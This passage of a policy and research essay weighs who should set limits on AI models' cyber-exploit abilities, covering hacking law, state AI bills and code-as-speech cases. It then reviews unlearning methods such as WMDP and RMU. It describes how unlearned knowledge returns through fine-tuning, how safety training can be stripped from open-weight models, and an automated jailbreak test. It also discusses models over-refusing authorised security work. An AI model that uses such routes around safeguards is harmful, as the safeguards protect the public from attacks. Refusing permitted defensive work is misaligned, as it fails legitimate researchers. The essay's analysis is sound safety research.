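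The result of comparing a model with available tools depends heavily on which tools count as available. Anthropic's comparison included GPT-5.5, which the US government could also have ordered offline, and Kimi K2.7, which it could not. If rival commercial models count, each company can excuse its newest model by pointing to a competitor's, and the acceptable level of danger rises with every release. It seems safer to compare a model with tools that no government or company can withdraw, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

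Comparing single answers can also miss gains in speed and reliability. Two models may both find a flaw, but one may find it in minutes and the other only after a hundred false leads that an expert has to check. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by scoring a bypass lower if it produces many wrong answers.

Gain is easier to use for judging a failure afterwards than for deciding which requests to block, because classifiers must often act before anyone knows what the model will find. When a user asks Fable 5 to search some code, nobody can tell whether the search will turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that no other model could have found.

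For the invented flaw, the gain from a bypass would fall over time, and faster at some levels than at others:

| What the model reveals | No other tool can find the flaw | Widely available models can find it | Scanners detect it and an exploit is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | None | None | None |
| Level 2: which function in which version | Large | Small | None |
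| Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | Large, since it also gives away the flaw | Small, if those models can write one too | None |
| Level 4: a dependable exploit with delivery | Very large | Still large, if those models can't write one | Small or none |

The gain from Level 4 would probably last longest. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 until it had to produce complete exploits. This may not hold for every flaw, since even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

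## Who should decide?

In June 2026, Anthropic decided what the public could do with Fable 5, and the Commerce Department overruled the company in one evening. No legislature had voted on either decision. Courts, the people who make and maintain software, the security profession or an international body could also decide. Each of these candidates has some knowledge or authority that the others lack.

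### Six candidates

| Who | What they know | Speed | Interests | Whom they answer to | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and courts | What witnesses tell them, and for courts the full facts of one case | Usually years | Votes, for legislators | Voters, higher courts, the constitution | Everyone in the country |
| Executive agencies | Secret intelligence on attackers, and test results if companies cooperate | Hours to years | Defending networks, and sometimes breaking into them | Ministers and courts, often in private | Companies and people within reach of their country's law |
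| AI companies | What their models can do and what users ask for | Days to weeks | Sales, and avoiding blame | Owners, customers, regulators | Their own users |
| Software makers and maintainers | Their own code, and how long a fix will take | Hours to months | Fewer attacks, less embarrassment | Customers, if they have any | Almost nobody, though they choose when to release a fix |
| The security profession | How attack and defence work in practice | Days for an opinion, years for a qualification | Good tools and paying clients | Clients and professional bodies | Nobody, unless a law or a company relies on its judgement |
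| Standards and international bodies | What their members tell them | Years | Agreement among members | Member companies or states | Nobody directly |

Agencies look best in this table because they can act fast and bind companies, but they can test only the models they can access. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the UK AI Security Institute has resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. The institute would struggle to decide what British users may have if a foreign government can block its access to the models.

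AI companies know most about their own models, and outsiders have to take much of what they say on trust. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) describes security professionals' concern about the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. One critic, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the attack would work or how the hijacked machines would escape the police. Amodei may still be right, but if outsiders can't check a company's account of the danger, they can't easily tell whether its limits on cyber knowledge are too strict or too loose.

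Software makers know the most about a particular flaw but have the least obligation to act on it. Britain has relied on voluntary codes to get them to improve. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its October budget to hold a consultation in 2027 on who should pay when insecure products lead to a breach. Makers who had to pay might fix flaws faster, or they might try harder to stop people from publishing them.

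### How criminal law uses intent

Many legislatures have already drawn a line around hacking tools, based largely on intent. Many of these laws are modeled on the Budapest Convention, a computer crime treaty that European states, the United States, Canada and Japan signed in 2001. Article 6 requires members to punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute certain tools for breaking into or damaging computers. It also covers stolen passwords.

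The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty describes how the drafters chose the wording. They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove it. They also rejected covering every tool, because then only the accused person's intent would separate a crime from ordinary work. Their compromise has two conditions:

- Someone designed or adapted the tool "primarily" for committing a computer offence, which usually leaves out dual-use tools.
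- The accused person specifically intended the tool to be used for such an offence.

Article 6 also states that it does not cover authorised testing or the protection of a computer system.

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in 2007 as section 202c, which punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or spreading programs "whose purpose" is such a crime. Legislators left out Article 6's word "primarily", and security specialists worried that they had become criminals. The manager of a penetration-testing company complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that his staff needed malware from anonymous hacker forums. A Berlin professor who gave his students scanning tools, and had heard that a few had misused them, also complained.

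Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) but read the law narrowly. A program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it with the aim of committing these crimes, and that aim must be outwardly apparent. Being well suited to crime is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section. Testers may even obtain real malware if the system's owner has agreed to the test.

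### Where German law still fails researchers

The court's reading protects people who have tools, but it does much less for people who find a flaw without being asked. They can still violate section 202a, which bans unauthorised access to protected data whatever the reason. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from the German Informatics Society, point out that such researchers incriminate themselves by reporting what they found.

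The best-known example is the Modern Solution case, in which the courts convicted an IT specialist who had discovered a serious hole in the company's online-shopping software and checked it himself. The password he used was stored unencrypted, but a regional court still treated the data as specially protected. Petersen and colleagues put the conviction under section 202c. *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*, from the technology news site heise, ties it to section 202a, which fits better because the dispute was about access rather than tools.

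Asking for permission before testing a product often doesn't work. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the product owners contacted never replied, and only about 13% of those asked allowed testing without restrictions. A modern car contains parts from many suppliers, and a tester may need consent from each.

Germany's politicians broadly agree that the law needs to change. Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, reports that the last government produced only a ministry draft and that the present one has made only a vague promise. The draft would have left section 202c unchanged, on the theory that ethical hackers lack the required intent. heise's *CCC* reports that the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's main hacker association, wanted the section abolished.

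Petersen and colleagues want intent to cause harm to become part of the offence, so that researchers would no longer have to prove their good intentions. This would help dishonest people as well as honest ones. heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, discussing the earlier draft, raises the possibility that real offenders would claim the protection meant for researchers.

Belgium and Portugal have a partial answer. Both exempt people who meant no harm, but only if they also report the flaw promptly. Someone who planned to steal data is unlikely to report the flaw, so a report is decent evidence of intent. Poland's exemption is simpler and more generous, covering anyone who acts solely to secure a system, but it leaves a court with less evidence of their intent.

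### Britain's broader offence

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers more than the German law. According to *Computer misuse offences*, the text on the government's legislation website, it is a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for an offence, even if the supplier doesn't want it to be. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", so both exploits and written descriptions of flaws can count. The maximum sentence is two years, and the section contains no defence for research.

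The Berlin professor would have faced more legal risk in Britain, because he knew that a few students misused his tools. It is not clear how many students would have to do so before misuse becomes "likely".

Ministers have accepted part of the case for reform. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", as CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) reports. In a February committee debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the opposition proposed a review of such a defence, but only for the offence of unauthorised access. A defence limited to that offence would not help someone charged under section 3A with supplying exploit code. In May, Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that its proposal was "much narrower" than researchers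 had hoped.

For the invented flaw, section 202c doesn't cover an explanation at level 1 or 2, because an explanation isn't a program. Code that crashes the library is a program, but its usual purpose is to prove that the flaw exists. A level 4 exploit is harder to classify, because the same file could be written for a client's test, which is a lawful purpose, or for a break-in, which is a criminal one. In Britain, material at all four levels can count as an "article" once it is in a file, so liability depends almost entirely on what the sender intended or believed.

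Prosecutors have months to investigate whether a case meets the legal test, and they can examine messages and payments and question a suspect. An AI model has neither that time nor that evidence, so a company can't simply copy the test into a refusal policy.

### AI laws without a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. The US Justice Department announced a limited one in May 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or change which requests an AI model will fulfil.

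Ten new state AI measures have not filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that, as of 24 August, none contained a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model, and none created new offences for researchers. The measures come from seven states, and four are now law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large AI developers to plan for catastrophes and report serious incidents.

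Most of these laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary penetration test does anywhere near this much harm. But Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, expects the laws to affect them anyway. A developer can't know in advance which request will lead to a catastrophe, so it restricts the model's abilities that might contribute to one. If the developer has a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks but no duty to check whether a user has permission, refusing is the safer choice.

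Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference, and that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Finding out whether the laws made refusals more common would require counting refusals before and after the laws took effect.

The measures differ in which cyberattacks they cover. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish criminals from contracted testers. California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. This wording excludes tests that a person directs, but an authorised test that an AI agent runs by itself overnight falls outside these measures only because it does too little damage.

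Connecticut has the best definition of a cyberattack, which requires that the access was unauthorised or went beyond the permission given. Developers therefore don't have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, but the law doesn't forbid them to block those tests. Congress has not passed a frontier-AI law that could protect authorised testing nationally.

### Source code as speech

American legislators also face a constitutional limit that comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued.

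In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the First Amendment protects it. They also held that the licensing system was a "prior restraint", meaning that officials could stop speech before it happened. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, and applicants had no prompt way to get a judge to review the decision. But the appeals court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

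*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online for a course. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that the government may still regulate code because of what it does, if the public interest is substantial and the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

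A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting or linking to a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

So "code is speech" is a weaker protection than the slogan suggests. Courts might well uphold a narrow law against distributing working exploits at level 4, because an exploit does something when someone runs it, but they would almost certainly strike down a licence requirement for explaining level 1 in plain English. Level 2 is less clear when a flaw is still unpatched, because its location is pure information but may be all that a skilled attacker needs. The June directive had some of the features that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*, including the lack of a published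 standard, but courts have yet to settle whether an AI model's answers count as anyone's speech.

The First Amendment also limits only the government, so AI companies can restrict much more than legislators could, without having to justify it to a judge. Anthropic, for example, can refuse to explain memory errors to anybody, although Congress could not forbid a textbook to explain them. Officials who pressed a company to impose such restrictions could face a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

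### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models limit how well any boundary works, whoever draws it. People run these models on their own or rented computers, so the developer can't block requests, verify users' identities or search the logs. No government can recall copies already downloaded. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers can remove a model's safety training and then train it further for attacks, which could make it more useful to them than a closed model.

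Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who specialises in machine learning, says open-weight models are "only a few months behind" closed ones. He gives no data, and his estimate is for models in general, not for cyber tasks. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested could write working exploits for many known flaws, but finding a new flaw in a large program is a different task.

Even if the general lag is small, the gap in writing complete exploits may be large, like the one Anthropic found between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. So "a few months" is a reasonable guess for levels 2 and 3 of the invented flaw, but less so for level 4 when the flaw is new. A proper estimate would require running the same exploit-writing tests on the best models of both kinds.

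If an open-weight model can already do something, blocking it in a closed model mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. The block may still stop unskilled or impatient criminals, since running a large model takes expensive hardware and some technical effort. If no open-weight model has the ability yet, a company can keep it from attackers by blocking it, but only until an open-weight model can do the same thing.

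This is less of a problem for criminal law. Unauthorised access is a crime whichever model the intruder used, although the police still have to find the intruder.

### Three positions

**A power to block releases.** Some politicians want the state to decide whether a powerful model can be released to the public. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a partial version of this power in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A full version would also let officials reject a model that did badly in the tests.

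A statute would bind every company in the country, whereas a developer that holds back a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The statute could also require published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which were missing in June.

An American agency can't block a Chinese developer from publishing weights, so delaying an American model gains roughly as much time as the best open-weight models need to catch up. A few months can help, as Mozilla's early use of Mythos Preview on Firefox showed. A delay helps much less if the model adds nothing to what people can already download, or if defenders can't use the model in the meantime. The power to block a release therefore makes most sense for models with a demonstrated lead in writing exploits, and when it is combined with early access for the people who have to patch the software.

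One position is that AI companies should decide where the boundary lies and give verified users more access. Anthropic and OpenAI do this through their access tiers. The companies see real requests, can correct a mistake in days or weeks, and can treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous user, a level of detail no legislature could write into rules.

The companies that decide who counts as a legitimate defender also sell the product. If they turn down an independent researcher, even one with an excellent record, that researcher has no outside body to appeal to. The two companies have also changed their rules several times in 2026, which is good for accuracy but makes it harder for people who rely on access to do their jobs. These problems are mainly a reason to supervise the companies, for instance by requiring them to publish refusal rates for verified users and to let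 an independent reviewer hear complaints. They don't show that an agency would make better decisions.

**Wide availability with monitoring.** Saxe wants companies to make frontier cyber abilities widely available in closed models, then watch for abuse and respond quickly. He argues that defenders would gain more from these models than attackers would. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to what they can do. They are also unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. He concludes that restricting these models would mostly hurt defenders.

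Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years, and this has not transformed crime. That is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but writing scam messages is a different skill from writing exploits.

The argument is persuasive for levels 1 to 3 of the invented flaw, where the help is modest and many defenders need it. It is weaker for level 4. Monitoring works after the model has answered, and an attacker with a dependable exploit for an unpatched flaw may need only one answer. Greater numbers also don't help defenders much if each hospital has to install its own patches. Saxe's claim that attackers avoid closed models depends partly on the blocking he wants to relax, and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign shows that some attackers use commercial models anyway.

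He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he argues, much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese models that execute commands on its servers, and he thinks this danger far outweighs the extra help to attackers. His concern about dependence is reasonable, but his case for closed models relies on monitoring, and nobody can monitor a model once people have downloaded it. American companies could reduce the dependence by releasing open-weight models that match the Chinese ones without exceeding them at writing exploits.

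## Which boundary works as a target for unlearning?

Since nobody can monitor downloaded models, it would help to remove dangerous knowledge before release. To do this by unlearning, developers have to turn a boundary into a forget set and a retain set. In cybersecurity, the best sets would probably combine expert judgements with closely matched harmless examples. But even good sets can have only a limited effect, because a model can find flaws by reading code, without remembering anything a developer would have thought to remove.

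### How the WMDP benchmark drew its line

Researchers who test unlearning on cyber knowledge mostly use *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) as their target. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

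WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Li and colleagues used a proxy because a public test of the most dangerous knowledge would have spread that knowledge. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard and wrote questions only about the middle one:

| Hazard | Cyber example | What Li and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ransomware is a type of malware | Tried to preserve it |
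| Middle | Reverse engineering, as a step towards finding vulnerabilities | Tested it and tried to remove it |
| High | Capabilities for attacking power grids | Left it out, expecting that removing the middle level would reduce it too |

Li and colleagues reasoned that a cyberweapon has several components, such as a payload and a means of infecting machines, so a model that doesn't understand the components is less help in building the weapon. Because many components are also useful to defenders, they preferred offensive ones, to avoid removing knowledge that people need for protection.

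The questions follow four stages of an attack, simplified from the Kill Chain and ATT&CK. The stages are reconnaissance, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, exploitation, and post-exploitation. The questions are very unevenly distributed:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | 20 |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 |
| Exploitation | 272 |
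| Post-exploitation | 182 |

Li and colleagues focused on weaponization because it is often the hardest stage. Writing an exploit for a valuable target can take skilled people years, but once someone packages it, much less skilled attackers can use it. Google's experts later reached a similar view when they estimated the costs of famous attacks.

This emphasis makes the benchmark an awkward target for unlearning. In 881 of the cyber questions (44%), the model must interpret source code, low-level machine instructions or network data. These questions test how well a model reads technical material as much as what it remembers. A developer can look for text that contains a fact and try to remove the fact, but it is much less obvious which text the model learned to read code from.

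### What export control left out

Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question that contained sensitive information, and dropped the flagged questions. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, two more experts checked every question. Li and colleagues also had the whole benchmark assessed against US export rules, with help from outside lawyers.

Export control influenced the best-known cyber unlearning target only by determining what was left out. A public forget set can't include material that is too sensitive to publish, so the most hazardous knowledge is missing from the set developers use for unlearning.

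Whether this matters depends on how good the proxy is. Li and colleagues used 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld to check whether unlearning reached beyond the public ones. The model was about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, but they report no such check for cyber, so it is still a guess that a model which has lost the middle level of cyber knowledge has also lost the high level.

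### Turning questions into text

Unlearning needs passages of text as well as test questions. To build the cyber forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "red team", "firewall bypass", "dynamic analysis" and "fuzzing tutorial" (fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it breaks). The AI model Mixtral then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cyber content, and the team kept those that scored at least 9.

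Mixtral was instructed to label a passage offensive if it had enough procedure, detail or code for a reader to carry out an attack, but not if it merely discussed attacks. This is a fairly sensible boundary, which should exclude a level 1 explanation of the invented flaw and include a level 4 exploit. But experts chose only the topics, and Mixtral classified each passage, so the set that Zhu and colleagues used as the expert-made alternative to a model-written textbook was also partly a model's work.

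The search terms also match a lot of defensive work. The invented library's maintainers would probably use fuzzing to look for memory errors, and a good fuzzing tutorial contains plenty of procedure.

For the retain set, Li and colleagues collected text about subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. None of their search terms concerned defending a computer. In the end they used Wikipedia articles instead, because their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. If the two were too similar, the model relearned what it was supposed to forget.

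The training data therefore separated hacking instructions from encyclopedia articles. Nothing in the retain set represented the distinction between exploiting a flaw and fixing it, which is the one that matters most to defenders.

### The loss that RMU minimises

Li and colleagues call their unlearning method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The initial release used a related method called CUT, so both names appear in versions of the paper. CUT was designed to push the model's internal processing of dangerous text in a "novice-like" direction. Further experiments showed that the effect depended on the size of the push rather than its direction, so RMU uses a random direction.

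A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. RMU chooses one layer and trains the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = F + α × R

F = average of ‖h′(t) − c × u‖² over the forget set

R = average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the retain set

The symbols mean the following:

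- t is a token in the text.
- h(t) is the original model's activations for that token at the chosen layer, and h′(t) is the activations in the copy that RMU is changing.
- u is a random direction of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
- c is a number that sets how far to push the activations in that direction.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two sets of activations.
- α is the weight given to keeping knowledge compared with losing it.

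F is small when dangerous text produces activations close to c × u, a large and meaningless signal that is hard for later layers to process. R is small when the model handles the retain set much as it did before. Li and colleagues found that changing three layers was enough. They chose c and α separately for each model, with c set to 6.5 for the smallest model and 300 for the other two.

The formula contains no measure of harm. If a developer swapped the two sets, RMU would train the model to forget the encyclopedia and keep the hacking instructions. Knowledge from text in neither set has no direct protection, and whether the model keeps it depends on how closely the text's activations resemble those of the forget set. A guide to patching the invented library shares most of its vocabulary with a guide to exploiting it, so the model may forget how to patch the library unless similar guides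 are in the retain set. Increasing α doesn't help much, because it only strengthens protection for text already in the retain set.

### What RMU removed

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score about 25%. The last three columns come from MMLU, a general test of academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP cyber | Computer security | College computer science | All MMLU subjects |
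|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU brought the models' scores on hazardous cyber questions close to guessing and lowered their average general-knowledge score by only one or two points, but their computer-security scores fell much more. Yi-34B lost about 84% of its advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and about 64% of its advantage on ordinary security questions. The ordinary questions are introductory, and many cover things a system administrator should know.

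Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much", and they blame the Wikipedia retain set. They published their unused collections of computing text so that other researchers could try to unlearn more precisely. Adding computing text to the retain set might help, but text about databases and web development would still not protect knowledge of defensive security from being unlearned.

Unlearning might also worsen the code that a model writes. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. A company that removed this knowledge to prevent attacks could end up with a coding assistant that introduces more security flaws.

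### When the two sets overlap

Tests can miss this kind of damage if the forget and retain questions have little in common. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark that makes them overlap, for instance by combining a question about forgotten material with one about retained material in a single query. Unlearning methods that looked highly effective on older benchmarks failed on even simple combinations. Real security questions often combine the two kinds of material as well. A maintainer may ask in one message how to fix the invented flaw and how to trigger it to confirm that the fix works.

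*ConceptGuard* (2026) deliberately covers the same concepts in its forget and retain sets. For each concept that people can use for good or harm, it pairs harmful examples in the forget set with harmless ones in the retain set. The goal is to prevent harmful applications of a concept while preserving the concept itself.

This better describes what defenders want, but it stretches the meaning of unlearning. Suppose one request in a pair is for a test that crashes a local copy of the invented library, and the other is for the same test to crash a stranger's server. Both requests require the same knowledge, so a model that answers only the first has learned when to refuse without forgetting anything.

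Developers can estimate the side effects of unlearning before they start. *PreUnlearn* (2026) looked for features of the data that predict how much an unlearning method will damage other knowledge. The best predictors were comparisons between the forget set and the material used to test the model afterwards, such as their average similarity. Features of the forget set alone predicted the damage less well. This held across several unlearning methods, but the paper did not test RMU, and methods like it may behave differently.

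For cyber, a developer could compare a proposed forget set with a few hundred real questions from system administrators, and discard or rewrite the passages that most resemble them. This check could be useful and take little work. But those passages might also include the most useful attack instructions, so a forget set that spares more of what administrators need could be less effective at removing hazardous knowledge.

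### An attempt to separate attack from defence

If matched pairs show which harmless uses to protect, perhaps a method can shield those uses while it removes the harmful ones. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried this in three steps:

1. Run 2,076 harmless questions from *ConceptGuard* through a model and record the activations that enter some of its last layers.
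2. Find the main directions in those activations, enough to account for 95% of their strength. On average, these took up only 8% of the available dimensions.
3. Train the model to do worse on passages from WMDP's cyber forget set, but allow changes only in the remaining 92%.

The protection works by applying every weight change, ΔW, only to the part of an activation outside the protected directions. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, then P = I − VVᵀ removes them from any activation (I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged). For an activation h that lies entirely within the protected directions, Ph = 0, so ΔWPh = 0 and the weight change has no effect on it. Real harmless activations also have small components outside those directions, so they can still change a little.

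Ronchetti tested the method on four small open-weight models from 2025 and 2026:

| Model | WMDP cyber | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Three models kept almost all of their cyber knowledge. Granite lost most of its advantage over guessing, but it also lost most of its general knowledge. A second version of the method, which edits the weights in a single calculation without training, had the same problem. Whenever the cyber score fell substantially, the general score fell too.

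The method did better at making models refuse. Qwen's compliance with the harmful requests in *ConceptGuard* fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it refused none of the matched harmless requests. But SmolLM almost never refused anything, before or after the training. Ronchetti suggests that the training strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, and accepts that the method mostly doesn't erase the underlying facts.

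The results on harmless requests are also less reassuring than they look, because Ronchetti counted whether the model answered, not whether it answered correctly. Granite answered 99.8% of the harmless requests even after its general score had collapsed. Ronchetti didn't run RMU on the same models, so it isn't clear which method causes less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

If refusals are the realistic goal, developers can get them without changing the weights at all. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, had a model summarise forget sets as written refusal rules, which led two models to refuse 94% and 97% of WMDP's cyber questions but only about 3% of MMLU. (MMLU covers 57 subjects, so this average could still hide many refusals on computer security.)

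### Removing examples and removing abilities

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, which is part of the difficulty. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separating them. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, such as one person's medical records, while unlearning removes everything those examples represent.

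They define untraining and unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch on less data. Let D be all the training data, S the forget set, and S* every example in D that shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. A perfectly untrained model would match one trained on D without S, and a perfectly unlearned model would match one trained on D without S*.

The difference is large for common knowledge. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 explanations of memory errors, and a developer puts 50 of them in the forget set. A model trained without those 50 would still understand memory errors from the other 9,950. Untraining aims only to match that model, so it would succeed while changing almost nothing. But if the location of the invented flaw appears in only one obscure notice, untraining that notice could be enough to remove the fact.

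Triantafillou and colleagues classify the removal of hazardous knowledge as unlearning, so the method has to generalise from the forget set to text the developer never collected. They cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods meant for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. A cyber forget set is always incomplete in this way, because nobody can collect every useful explanation of an attack. Developers may not even know whether the model trained on the passages they did collect.

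The definition works only when removing some identifiable part of the data, S*, makes sense, and this limit is important for cyber. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as an image model's ability to detect edges, which may come from many different pictures and has no natural set of examples to remove.

Finding software flaws looks more like detecting edges than knowing a fact. A model may learn it from security tutorials, bug reports, code reviews, programming lessons and millions of ordinary corrections to code. If S* includes all of these, a model trained without them would barely be able to program, but if S* includes only the security tutorials, much of the ability to find flaws may survive.

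### Does the removal last?

Li and colleagues tried several ways to recover what RMU had removed. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to see whether the answers were still there, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also used an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B, which got the original model to answer one biology prompt and one cyber prompt in fewer than 50 steps. The altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. This is encouraging, although the jailbreak was tested on only one prompt per subject.

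Further training was much more effective. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the cyber forget set after unlearning, its WMDP score recovered. They argue that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can avoid this by unlearning just before it gives customers access. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which even a small amount of training on harmless, unrelated data brought hazardous knowledge back.

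This suggests the methods often hide knowledge more than they delete it. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the model's processing when the model detects a harmful subject. If so, RMU would work a little like a safety classifier inside the model, which is harder to switch off than a separate filter but leaves much of the knowledge in place.

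Ronchetti reports better resistance to further training, with Qwen showing no recovery on the cyber questions after 100 steps. But unlearning had lowered its score by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was very little to recover. The result is almost no evidence of how a model would behave after losing most of its cyber knowledge.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the field up to the middle of 2026 and distinguish three depths of removal:

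- Behavioural suppression: the model stops giving the information in response to ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation: the information also becomes weaker in the model's internal activations.
- True forgetting: the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set.

They think that suppression is enough for some problems, such as stopping a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

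Even their strictest standard, matching a model that never trained on the forget set, may be too weak for cyber. Such a model could learn the same things from the rest of its training data, so in Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, this "true forgetting" is only untraining. A developer could meet the standard and still release a model that explains how to exploit memory errors.

### Ability without the targeted knowledge

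Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often a fairly specific fact or pattern, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge.

A model must rely on a capability to find the invented flaw before anyone has reported it, because a forget set cannot contain a location that nobody has published. If the model can search the web, it can look up general techniques that a developer has removed from its weights.

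The most relevant evidence from a leading company concerns training rather than unlearning. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, and it kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 made at least some progress on nearly as many open-source targets as Mythos 5, so it could clearly find flaws without training on cyber tasks. This isn't very surprising, since a model that is good at debugging has to be good at noticing mistakes in code.

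Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at the next step, writing complete exploits. One explanation is that finding a flaw depends largely on general programming skill, while turning it into a reliable exploit takes specialised practice. If so, developers could weaken level 4 by controlling what a model practises in training, even though they cannot weaken level 2.

But these figures can't establish that explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and Mythos 5 might write better exploits because it is more capable in general. "Some progress" is a low threshold, which could hide differences in how well the two models find flaws. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with cyber tasks and one without, and compare them at each step from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

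Even on the favourable reading, the reduction is partial, since Opus 5 still succeeded in about half of its attempts to exploit Firefox.

### The four boundaries as forget and retain sets

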